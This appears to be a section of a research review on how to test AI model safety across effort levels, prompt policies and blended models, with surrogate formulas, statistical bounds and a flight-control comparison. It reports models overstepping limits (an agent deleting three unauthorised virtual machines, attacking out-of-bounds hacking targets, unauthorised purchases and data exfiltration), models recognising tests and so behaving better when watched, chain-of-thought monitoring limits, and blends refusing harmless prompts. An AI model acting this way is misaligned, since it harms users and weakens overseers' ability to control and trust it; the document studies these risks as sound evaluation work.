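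### Which effort levels the safety results cover

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to the introduction, OpenAI shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. It presents safety results less uniformly, both in this card and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model and property | Effort level for the published result |
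|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, disallowed content | One score per model, no level named |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning about how it will be graded | One level |
| GPT-5.6, the same measure in simulated use | A mixture of levels that matches real use |
| GPT-5.6, how much its reasoning reveals to a monitor | Plotted by length of reasoning, with a breakdown at medium effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, obeying restrictions and honesty | Main comparisons quoted at maximum effort |
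| GPT-6 Astra, awareness of being tested | "xhigh" and maximum |

A mixture that matches real use is a good basis for predicting how much harm users will encounter overall, but it can't show that every level passes. In a hypothetical example, 5% of conversations run at the highest effort and have a violation rate of 1%, while the rest have a rate of 0.05%. The published average would be about 0.1%, and the rate at the highest level would be about ten times that.

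Results at maximum effort are more useful to a cautious reader if the model behaves worst at that setting. There is some evidence that it does. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions in internal coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest effort levels.

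For some other properties, low effort is the more worrying setting. A monitor that reads the chain of thought generally catches more when the chain is longer. Long reasoning is also harder for a model to disguise. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, it complied in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens. With reasoning switched off, a monitor can check only the model's actions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with reasoning off and found that it could do far more that way than earlier models could. OpenAI has no current plans to offer the setting to users.

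Capability doesn't always peak at the highest effort level either. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrects the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". This is only one benchmark and the difference may be small, but testing only at max effort would have missed Fable 5's best result.

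Tests may be less trustworthy at high effort. Apollo Research looked for signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that the model knew it was being tested, and found them in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at maximum. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Because of this awareness and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

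This weakens some of OpenAI's most favourable comparisons, which were run at maximum effort. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo ran different tests, so its percentages don't apply directly to this one. OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It means situations by "settings", but the warning applies equally to effort levels without a published result.

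OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same hacking test. Neither passage explains the difference. The lower figure may come from another effort level or an average over several, in which case the choice of level changes this result by about seven percentage points.

The same effort level can also involve different amounts of reasoning in different versions of a model. OpenAI notes that when it compares versions at the same requested effort, the length of the reasoning may have changed during training. A result for "high" in one version therefore may not hold for "high" in the next.

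### Settings written as instructions

The clearest case of a developer testing two settings but none in between involves a written instruction. OpenAI gives its computer-using agents a confirmation policy, which sets when the model must stop and ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI measured unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces with no policy and with the default one. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

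| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, default policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, default policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can write their own policy. One might require approval for purchases but not for emails, which puts it somewhere between the two columns for each model. The table doesn't show whether a model treats each rule separately, so it can't confirm that the rate for purchases would be near the default-policy column and the rate for emails near the other. For GPT-6 Astra, one kind of failure rose from 4.3% to 4.5% under the default policy, although that could easily be noise.

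Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Testing only the second wording would have given little warning of how the model behaved under the first. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6's overreach could be more pronounced under system prompts that stressed persistence.

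OpenAI controls some settings itself. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. It also applies stricter rules for users under 18, and it tested teenage safety with those rules switched on. These settings are easier to cover in testing than a policy that customers write, because OpenAI knows every version it will run.

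### New versions and smaller models

Developers test new models more thoroughly than they test settings within a model. When OpenAI updated two of its smaller models in October 2026, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), prompt injection and alignment. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the test with the planted target. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. OpenAI thus runs new tests when it releases a model under a new name or as a dated update, even if it has already assessed other models in the same family. Yet a user who moves from low to maximum effort may change the model's behaviour more than some updates do.

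Developers have good reason to test every model in a family, because testing only the largest and smallest can miss the highest score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Terra, the middle of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored highest, at 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. With so few questions, Terra's lead may be due to chance.

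### Company frameworks and European rules

AI laboratories' safety frameworks mostly deal with a range of settings by focusing on the most capable one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model can reach a dangerous level of capability and adds safeguards if it can. OpenAI tried several ways of drawing out GPT-5.6's abilities and treats the results as a lower bound, since further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. It classified all three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the level below Critical.

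This works well for checking whether any setting reaches the threshold, because the company can then put safeguards around all of them without knowing exactly where the dangerous settings lie. It helps less with a requirement that every setting must meet, such as refusing at least 99% of harmful requests, because finding the most capable setting doesn't identify the one that refuses least. In the middle of Hu and colleagues' Gemma range, for example, academic ability was at its highest and the ToxiGen score was near its lowest.

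The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a chapter on safety and security, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also need not publish summaries of their safety reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

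These exemptions are the closest the European rules come to addressing whether safety can be inferred from a tested neighbour. They depend on comparing one model with another, so applying them to a slider requires deciding whether each setting counts as a model. The comparison also rests partly on benchmark scores, and a blend can match its parent on one benchmark but not on another. At λ = 0.9, Gemma nearly matched its instruction-tuned version at following instructions but scored far below it on ToxiGen, so a company that compared only instruction following would find the two models similar.

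Small differences can also add up. If a model that qualified by its similarity to a tested model could serve as the reference for the next one, ten successive differences of two percentage points would total twenty. Comparing every setting with a fully tested model avoids this.

Rules on modifying existing models fit blending poorly because they tend to measure how much training someone has added. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Averaging two published models uses no training compute, so by that measure someone could halve a model's safety score by blending it with its base version and not count as the provider of a new model.

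## Predicting untested blends from tested ones

A developer who blends two models has only one number to vary and can feasibly test a hundred values of it. With eight models, there are 19,448 possible blends if the shares vary in steps of 10% and add up to 100%. Testing one blend of a 9-billion-parameter model took nearly nine minutes of GPU time in *SLIM*, so testing them all would take about 2,800 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore test a few blends, fit a simple formula called a surrogate to their scores, and use it to predict the scores of the rest.

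### Fitting a curve to three measurements

The usual surrogate is a quadratic. For two models, three measurements determine it: the scores M0 and M1 of the models themselves, and the score M½ of their equal blend. The prediction at any other setting is

q(λ) = (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)M0 + 4λ(1 − λ)M½ + λ(2λ − 1)M1

The multiplier in front of each score equals 1 at that score's own setting and 0 at the other two, so the curve passes through all three measurements.

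Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests at λ = 0, 95% at the midpoint and 90% at λ = 1. With these scores, the formula becomes 80 + 50λ − 40λ². It predicts 90% at λ = 0.25, 95% at λ = 0.75 and a peak of 95.6% at λ = 0.625.

Because the curve always fits its own three points perfectly, those points can't be used to check its accuracy anywhere else. If the blend at λ = 0.25 refused only 60% of requests, the formula would still give 90%. It can also give impossible values, such as a refusal rate of 101% at λ = 0.725 when the three tested scores are 80%, 99% and 98%.

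A quadratic through Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen scores for the Gemma-3-12B base model (43.2), the equal blend (43.3) and the instruction-tuned model (86.4) predicts 74.3 at λ = 0.9, but the measured score was 58.2. The scores stay nearly flat over much of the range and then rise sharply near λ = 1, and a quadratic cannot fit that shape.

Narrower features are even easier to miss. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, blends of a model trained to reason at length and one trained to answer directly gave suddenly much longer answers at one blending ratio. A curve fitted to three points would miss this increase unless one of the points was at that ratio.

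### From two models to eight

Simplex-Lattice Interpolation Merging, the method introduced in *SLIM* in October 2026, extends the three-point curve to any number of models. The experiments use eight experts fine-tuned from Gemma-2-9B and another eight from Llama-3.1-8B. In each set, two experts specialise in following instructions, two in mathematics, two in coding, one in translation and one in safety. The procedure has four steps:

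1. Test each of the eight experts alone.
2. Test the equal blend of every pair, which adds 28 tests.
3. Fit the quadratic that passes through all 36 scores.
4. Search the formula for the blend with the highest predicted average score, with no further tests.

With T experts and shares λ1, …, λT that sum to one, the formula is

q(λ) = Σ βk λk + Σ βij λi λj

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Each βk is the score of expert k alone. Each βij is four times the amount by which the equal pair beats the average of its two members. That makes T(T + 1)/2 coefficients, or 36 for eight experts, and no smaller number of tests could determine them all.

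None of the 36 tests involves more than two experts, so predicting the score of a larger blend requires assuming that experts interact only in pairs. For an equal blend of all eight, the formula gives 1.75 times the average pair score minus 0.75 times the average single score. The tests can't detect a failure that occurs only when three experts are combined. For example, a term in the harm rate proportional to λ1λ2λ3 is zero at all 36 tested points but could add ten percentage points at an equal blend of those three experts.

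### Good predictions of the average, worse ones of safety

*SLIM* checks the formula by comparing its predictions with measured scores for 150 new, randomly drawn blends in which all eight experts have some weight. The safety score is the percentage of 320 HarmBench requests that the model refuses, as judged by the WildGuard classifier. The table gives the average size of the prediction error and the spread of the measured scores (the width of the range containing their middle half), both in points out of 100.

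| Score | Gemma, error | Gemma, spread | Llama, error | Llama, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2.60 | 15.9 | 2.46 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 4.88 | 5.0 | 2.33 | 6.5 |
| Coding | 1.89 | 4.2 | 1.93 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 1.40 | 1.1 | 1.22 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 9.20 | 47.2 | 4.39 | 19.9 |
| Average of the five | 1.93 | 10.1 | 1.07 | 4.6 |

Safety has the largest error on both models. The average has a much smaller error, partly because safety makes up only a fifth of it, so a 9.2-point error in safety moves the average by 1.84 points. Errors in different domains also partly cancel. If they had all been in the same direction on every blend, the average would have been off by about 4.0 points on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama.

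The choice of test requests probably explains little of the safety error, since every blend answered the same 320 requests. Repeat measurements of the average score on other hardware also agreed to within 0.4 points. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the formula, which is too simple to capture how safety scores vary across blends.

The formula still ranks blends by safety very well. Its rank correlation is 0.94 on Gemma and 0.95 on Llama, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and about 0 means their orders are unrelated. The formula can rank blends well despite large errors because safety varies so much between them. A formula that is typically wrong by 9 points can still distinguish a blend that refuses 30% of harmful requests from one that refuses 80%.

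Whether a blend passes a safety limit, however, depends on its actual rate rather than its rank. A formula that overestimated every refusal rate by ten points would rank the blends perfectly, but it would also pass every blend that fell short of the minimum by less than ten points. If the limit is 1% harmful responses, a typical error of 4 or 9 points is several times the limit.

An error in scoring one expert can distort the predictions for many blends. On Gemma, one mathematics expert scored only 5.8% on the test used for fitting, because it wrote its answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. The formula uses that score to predict the results of every blend that contains the expert. This may be why the rank correlation for mathematics on Gemma is −0.24, although a similar fault on Llama did much less damage. A safety judge that misread one expert's style of refusal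 could distort a safety surrogate in the same way.

### Accuracy depends on which blends are checked

Only about one in 16 random blends of eight models gives any expert more than half the weight. A slider between two models, however, produces only blends of those two, which lie on the edge of the region of possible blends. *SLIM* therefore also checks the predicted average at 56 untested blends of two experts. The typical error is 1.74 points on Gemma and 1.38 on Llama, but the largest errors are 8.08 and 4.28. *SLIM* reports only the error in the average for these blends, so the error in safety could be much larger.

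A formula can predict one kind of blend well and another badly. *SLIM* also fits the same quadratic to 36 random blends instead of the planned ones, with a correction that discourages extreme coefficients. The resulting formula predicts other random blends of Gemma to within about 3 points, but its typical error on blends of two experts is about 11 points. Good results on held-out blends therefore support a formula only for blends of the same kind.

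### Why the best prediction is often too good

For Gemma, the method selected a blend with 45% of the weight on one instruction expert, 29% on the other and 26% on the safety expert. The formula predicted a safety score of 95.96, but the measured score was 84.38. The blend failed to refuse 50 of the 320 harmful requests, nearly four times the roughly 13 implied by the formula. If the pass mark were 90%, a developer who relied on the prediction would have released a model that failed the test.

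Searching for the highest prediction makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose ten blends all truly refuse 85% of harmful requests, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 92.7%, because the search selects the blend with the largest upward error. With 100 such blends, it will average about 97.5%. A formula that is unbiased across all blends can therefore greatly overestimate the refusal rate of the blend selected this way.

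The search in *SLIM* maximises the average score, so the formula can overestimate the average without overestimating every domain. On Llama, it slightly underestimated the chosen blend's safety, predicting 79.09 when the measured score was 81.25. It overestimated translation, predicting 42.58 when the measured score was 32.48. The predicted average was too high on both models, by 2.17 points on Gemma and 1.41 on Llama.

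For Gemma, the predicted average was also too high at most of the 16 blends close to the chosen one, mainly because of safety. The formula therefore seems to overestimate that whole region, and chance at a single point doesn't fully explain the result. Testing the chosen blend directly would take one more run of about nine minutes.

### Blends safer than all their components

Both chosen blends refused more HarmBench requests than any of the eight experts did alone. The results were different on WildGuardTest, a separate set of 749 harmful requests that was not used to choose the blends.

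| Model | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, WildGuardTest | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 75.6 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.1 |
| Official instruction-tuned model | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| Chosen blend | 84.4 | 58.5 | 81.2 | 75.2 |

The Llama blend contains only these two experts, 70% of the instruction-tuned model and 30% of the safety expert, so the three-point formula applies to it directly. In a repeat run, the equal blend of the two refused 77.8% of HarmBench requests. From this and the two experts' individual scores, the formula predicts 78.8% for the 70/30 blend, close to the measured 81.2%. Safety does rise in the middle between these two experts, at least on HarmBench, and a straight line between the endpoints would have predicted only 66.5%.

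On WildGuardTest, neither blend beats the official instruction-tuned model. The improvement therefore depends partly on the set of requests, and a surrogate fitted to HarmBench scores can't predict how a blend will do on other requests.

The Gemma blend also refused 5.6% of 940 harmless prompts, and the Llama blend refused 16.3%. *SLIM* doesn't report these rates for the single experts, so it isn't clear how much of the extra refusal on HarmBench came from a general reluctance to answer.

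Refusal scores can stay high even when a model is badly damaged. On Llama, *SLIM* multiplies all the chosen coefficients by the same factor, which takes the model outside the region where the formula applies. Coding accuracy falls from 55.4% at a factor of 1.5 to 0.4% at a factor of 2. At a factor of 3, the model solves fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, yet its safety score is 81.6, about the same as before. A surrogate fitted only to the safety scores would not show this damage.

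### MAP and the assumption of smoothness

*MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also fits a quadratic to measured blends, but it places its tests at random and fits a separate formula for each task. The coefficients that set a blend don't have to sum to one, so each formula for eight models has 45 numbers to fit instead of 36. For scores with a fixed range, such as accuracy, *MAP* passes the quadratic through an S-shaped function, which rules out predictions like the 101% above.

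They justify the quadratic by a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. The approximation is good if the models have stayed close to their common starting point. In one image model, the task vectors were 1–2% of the size of the original weights. That may be too far for safety, since Yang and colleagues' chat models could safely move only about 0.5–1.5% in a harmful direction. The two groups may have measured size differently, though.

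The fitted formulas in *MAP* explain about 95% of the variation in scores with two tasks and 30 tested blends (R² = 0.953), and about 87% with eight tasks and 250 blends (R² = 0.868). These are good fits, but the size of the remaining error depends on how much the scores vary. If safety scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.868 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

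Li and colleagues tested MAP on photographs, chest X-rays, several languages, mathematics and code, but not on safety. *SLIM* runs MAP on its own eight experts, with safety as one of the five scores, but it compares the blends that the two methods choose and doesn't check MAP's safety predictions against measurements.

### Surrogates that report their own uncertainty

A quadratic predicts a single number at each setting, while a Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for its prediction. The standard deviation is smaller near tested settings and larger away from them, because the model assumes that scores at nearby settings are correlated. In a common version, the correlation between the scores at two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which scores stay similar.

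The Gaussian process's uncertainty depends heavily on ℓ. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points before any test, and a tester then measures both ends of a two-model blend exactly. The uncertainty at λ = 0.5 is as follows.

| Length scale ℓ | Standard deviation at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.9 points |
| 0.1 | 10.0 points |

The two test results are the same in every row. A Gaussian process replaces the assumption that the curve is quadratic with an assumption about how quickly it can change, set by the length scale ℓ. Software normally estimates ℓ from the measured scores, so if those happen to lie on a smooth curve, it will choose a large ℓ and report narrow error bars, even over an untested spike.

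Most work on merging uses Gaussian processes to find good blends. Song and Zheng say this takes fewer tests than evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. *It's Morphing Time* (2024) uses this approach to search for merges that do well on several objectives. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian process to each score, then test the blend they expect to enlarge the hypervolume most. Their scores cover instruction following, mathematics and code, but not safety.

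In 11 of 12 comparisons, this search found a better set of compromises on held-out questions than random choice did. The exception was a plain two-model blend of Qwen3-4B, where random choice was very slightly better. With a single slider, a clever search for good blends offers little benefit. Agarwal and colleagues also note that small changes in the blending weight can lead to qualitatively different behaviour, which would violate the assumption behind a long length scale.

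A search of this kind mostly tests blends that are predicted to score well, so it may leave the unsafe regions almost unmeasured. *SLIM* uses a Gaussian-process search as a comparison, but that search models only the average of the five scores, so it gives no error bars for safety. On Llama, the blends it chose averaged 58.4, against 56.4 for the lattice method's blend, but they refused only 62.9% of HarmBench requests, compared with 80.3% for the lattice method's blend.

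### Using predictions to choose tests

Even inexact predictions can save work. Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, fit models that predict merged performance so that researchers can compare search algorithms without building and testing every merge. A wrong prediction in this setting results in a misleading comparison between algorithms.

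For safety, the ranking of blends is the reliable part of the prediction. A developer can fit a separate surrogate to the safety score, rank the permitted blends, and use the remaining tests on those predicted to be least safe. This is a simple directed search for the worst setting. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process, the developer can also test blends that look acceptable but have wide error bars. A variant of Li and colleagues' method similarly places new tests where the quadratic has fitted worst so far. In one two-task example, six random tests gave a poor estimate of the best compromises, and three more tests chosen this way improved it greatly.

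A failed test found this way is evidence that part of the range is unsafe. Even if every test passes, the developer is still relying on the formula for the untested blends. Widening the safety margin by the typical error doesn't solve this, because individual errors can be larger. On Gemma, the typical safety error was 9.20 points, but the error at the chosen blend was 11.59. A developer who subtracted 9.20 from the prediction would still have expected 86.8% and measured 84.4%.

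## How many settings must be tested, and what can replace testing

Passing tests at a finite number of settings cannot certify a continuous range without an assumption about how the harm rate behaves between those settings. The simplest assumption is a bound L on how much the harm rate can change per unit of λ.

### A bound for the whole range

Suppose no available setting is farther than ε from a tested one. This distance is the covering radius. With tests every 0.1 along a line, it is 0.05. The argument has three steps:

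1. Take any setting λ. Some tested setting λi lies within ε of it.
2. The harm rate changes by at most Lε over that distance, so s(λ) is at most s(λi) + Lε.
3. The true rate s(λi) is at most the measured rate plus an allowance for sampling error.

Together these give

worst rate anywhere ≤ worst measured rate + Lε + sampling error

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, proved a version of this for preference-conditioned language models. They fine-tune one model on opposite answers to the same dilemma, such as a risky choice and a cautious one. With M tested preferences and n examples at each, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the sampling error is

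√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For M preferences, these chances add up to at most M·e^(−2nt²). Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula without the 2 inside the logarithm. The 2 makes the formula slightly looser.

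The proof is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that a limit L exists and never measure it. They argue that training on opposed pairs makes L smaller, and that a pair covers the whole segment between its two preferences because every point on the segment is within half its length of one end. This distance argument applies to any two tested points, however the developer trained the model. If the two points are the ends of a slider from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.5, and keeping Lε below one percentage point requires the harm rate to always change by less than two percentage points per unit of λ.

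The bound also requires every score to lie between 0 and 1 and to change gradually with the preference on each example. The paper's own score can exceed 1, because it is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1%. A harmful-or-harmless verdict stays within the range but jumps from one value to the other, so a tester should apply the bound to the average harm rate instead.

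Wang and colleagues add in a footnote that the proof needs a further stability assumption if the data depend on the preference. This problem arises in safety tests even when the prompts stay the same, because the judge scores the model's own answers, which change with the setting. L must account for that change too. The developer also must not have used the n examples in training.

### Prompts per setting

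For 11 settings, a pass mark of 1% and 95% confidence in all the results together, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 30,000 prompts per setting to reduce the sampling error to one percentage point. This is more than necessary because the inequality allows for the sampling variation of rates near 50%, and rates near zero vary much less.

A direct calculation gives a far better result when the model fails on none of the test prompts. A setting with a true harm rate of 1% or more passes n prompts without a failure with probability at most 0.99^n. The chance of wrongly passing any of the 11 settings stays below 5% if 0.99^n is at most 0.05/11, which takes 537 prompts per setting. The tester can use the same prompts at every setting, because adding up the chances doesn't require the tests to be independent.

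Few models will give no harmful answers, though. Even one with a harm rate of 0.1% at every setting would give about six among the 5,907. Allowing up to five failures in 1,500 prompts at each setting gives the same 95% confidence, and this model would then pass at all 11 settings at least 95% of the time.

All of this treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. If the requirement concerns a fixed list of prompts, and the model always picks the most probable next word, running the whole list eliminates sampling error at the tested settings but doesn't reduce Lε.

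### How many settings

The steepest measured step in Hu and colleagues' Gemma sweep was 28.2 points over the last tenth of the range, or 282 points per unit of λ. With tests every 0.1, that slope makes Lε about 14 points. Testing more prompts at each setting can't reduce this, because even exact measurements at all 11 settings would allow for a harm rate of 14% between them.

Suppose the tester allots half a point of the 1% limit to Lε and half to sampling error, and puts each test at the centre of its own stretch of the range. The number of settings then equals the slope in points per unit. The table assumes no failures.

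| Steepest slope | Where it comes from | Settings | Prompts per setting | Answers to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Invented gentle curve | 10 | 1,058 | 10,580 |
| 75 | Llama with the uncensored skill, λ = 0.8 to 1 | 75 | 1,459 | 109,425 |
| 282 | Gemma's ToxiGen score, λ = 0.9 to 1 | 282 | 1,724 | 486,168 |

The Gemma slope comes from a test of recognising hateful text, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly harmful answers appear. A large developer might still be able to test 486,000 answers for one slider, but it would be hard to know that the slope is never steeper than 282.

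A looser limit is much easier to certify. If neighbouring settings a distance h apart have rates a and b, the rate between them can't exceed (a + b + Lh)/2, the value at which the steepest permitted rises from the two sides meet. For Llama with the mathematics skill, harmful compliance was 7.5% at λ = 0.2 and 7.0% at λ = 0.4. Even with L = 75, it can't exceed 14.75% between them, before any allowance for sampling error, so that stretch would pass a 20% limit with no further tests.

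A limit on curvature would also reduce the number of tests needed. If the curve's second derivative never exceeds D in size, the rate between two neighbours is at most Dh²/8 above the straight line joining them. In the earlier toy example with a harm rate of λ(1 − λ), the slope reaches 100 points per unit and D is 200. At a spacing of 0.1, the slope limit leaves room for an extra 5 points, while the curvature limit leaves room for only 0.25. But nobody has measured D for a language model either.

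Extra objectives add far more testing than extra prompts do. On a grid where the shares vary in steps of 10%, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 19,448 for eight. Zero failures in 1,281 prompts would be enough at each of the 19,448 settings, but testing them all would take about 25 million answers. A 10% step also covers the range less well with more objectives. With two, any blend can reach a tested setting by moving at most 5% of the total weight. With eight, a blend with six shares of 15% and two of 5% is 5 percentage points from the grid in every share, so 20% of the weight has to move.

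### Estimating the slope

A tester could estimate L from the sweep, but apart from sampling noise, that estimate can only be too low. Dividing the difference between two neighbouring results by the distance between their settings gives the average slope over that interval, and the true slope must be at least that steep somewhere inside it. Adding the mathematics skill to Llama cut harmful compliance by 9.5 points between λ = 0 and 0.2, an average of 47.5 points per unit of λ. If the whole drop happened within an interval of 0.02, the average slope there was 475 points per unit. If every test gives the same result, the estimate is zero, even if the curve spikes between two tested settings.

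Testing at more closely spaced settings reveals steeper slopes but also amplifies noise. At a rate of 10%, a measurement on 400 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such measurements on separate prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Dividing by a spacing of 0.1 gives a standard error of 21 points per unit for the slope. At a spacing of 0.01, it is 212 points per unit, about as large as the slopes the tester hopes to measure.

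For some small networks, a limit on how much the output can change can be proved mathematically. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves such a limit for a network with one hidden layer. It gives each parameter an influence coefficient between 0 and 2. For any input, the output changes by at most the sum of all the parameter changes, each multiplied by its coefficient.

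Such a sum gives a limit too loose to exclude anything in a large model, because it allows every change to push the output in the same direction. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B are 25.98 apart, or about 0.0003 per weight if the change is spread evenly over 7 billion weights. Those changes add up to about 2 million, so if every coefficient were 1, the inequality would allow the output to move by that much.

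### Alternatives to a dense grid

Other approaches replace the slope limit with a different assumption, or remove the untested settings.

| Approach | What it relies on | Main cost | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense grid | A known limit on the slope | Tests multiply with the slope and the number of objectives | Every setting passes |
| Directed search | The search reaches the worst setting | Many tests, each chosen from earlier results | This search found no failure |
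| Random settings | Use resembles the random draw | A few hundred settings | Failing settings are rare |
| Proved monotonicity | Harm only rises or only falls | A proof that is rarely available | The ends cover the range |
| Formal verification | An exact specification and a small network | Heavy computing | Every setting in a region passes |
| Tested settings only | Software that blocks the rest | Less choice for users | Every available setting passes |
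| Switching between tested models | No mixing within a task | Storage for several models | Average harm never exceeds the worst model's |
| Separate safeguard | It works at every setting | False alarms | It limits the harm it can recognise |

### Searching for the worst case in flight control

Before a new aircraft flies, engineers have to clear its control software by showing that it works throughout the flight envelope, even if the assumed mass, balance or aerodynamics are somewhat wrong. *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Bates, Mannchen and colleagues) describes the usual European method, which is to check every combination of the lowest and highest values of the uncertain quantities at each point on a grid of flight conditions. Each extra quantity doubles the number of checks, and the worst case may not be among the combinations checked.

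They compared checking the extremes with µ-analysis, which uses the aircraft's equations to calculate how much combined error the controller can tolerate. They tested both on a model of a Harrier jump jet with five uncertain quantities. In three of the seven flight conditions, the worst combination wasn't at the extremes. In one of these, the worst case found by checking the extremes had the centre of gravity and the moment of inertia at the ends of their ranges, but µ-analysis found a worse case with both close to the middle.

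Bates and colleagues also describe a problem similar to a spike between tested settings. Flexing of the airframe can produce high, narrow peaks in the µ calculation at particular frequencies, and a grid of frequencies can miss them. A finer grid takes more computation and still doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

A directed search uses the results so far to choose where to test next. In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga used one to clear a simulated combat aircraft at eight flight conditions and 51 angles of attack. With six uncertain quantities, testing one control loop took 22,710 evaluations on a grid and 19,220 with the search, and the two methods cleared almost the same conditions. With the full set of more than twice as many quantities, the search took 49,596 evaluations and about 15 hours. Varga estimated that the grid would have needed roughly 500 times its earlier effort,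 or nearly five months on the same computer.

The search on the full set found many unsafe conditions that had passed testing on the smaller, more practical grid, because that grid left out some of the quantities that mattered. A language model tester who varies λ but keeps the system prompt and conversation length fixed could miss failures in the same way.

A search can also get stuck at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search* notes that clearing a region requires finding the true worst case, which usually takes a huge amount of computing. In *Deterministic versus evolutionary optimisation methods for nonlinear robustness analysis*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite apply two methods that search the whole range. One repeatedly divides the range into smaller rectangles, and the other evolves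 a population of candidate points.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European project on flight clearance, separates methods that prove a region safe from methods that look for violations. A successful proof shows that the whole region is safe, provided the simplified model behind it is accurate enough, but a region may still be safe if the proof fails. A violation found by search is a real failure of the simulated aircraft, but finding none shows that the region is safe only if the search reached the true worst case. Airbus relied mainly on grids and random simulation at the time, and hoped the project would give it faster searches or "a continuously cleared region (rather than a finite set of points)".

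### A three-step clearance

*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) combines several methods to clear an uncrewed solar aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan for flight. The first is a grid of simulated tests, covering manoeuvres, gusts and faults at several speeds and altitudes. About 96% of these tests passed. Some of the failures were false alarms, in which the checking software wrongly flagged an intended intervention by the aircraft's protection system as poor control.

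Next, a search varied 11 quantities together, including altitude, speed, gust shape and errors in the aerodynamic data. It found conditions that violated three of the six limits it targeted. The load factor, for example, reached 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g. Weiser then took the worst aerodynamic errors from the search and ran 3,000 simulations with random gusts and flight conditions for each of the three cases, plus 3,000 without these errors. None of the 12,000 runs gave a worse result than the search had found.

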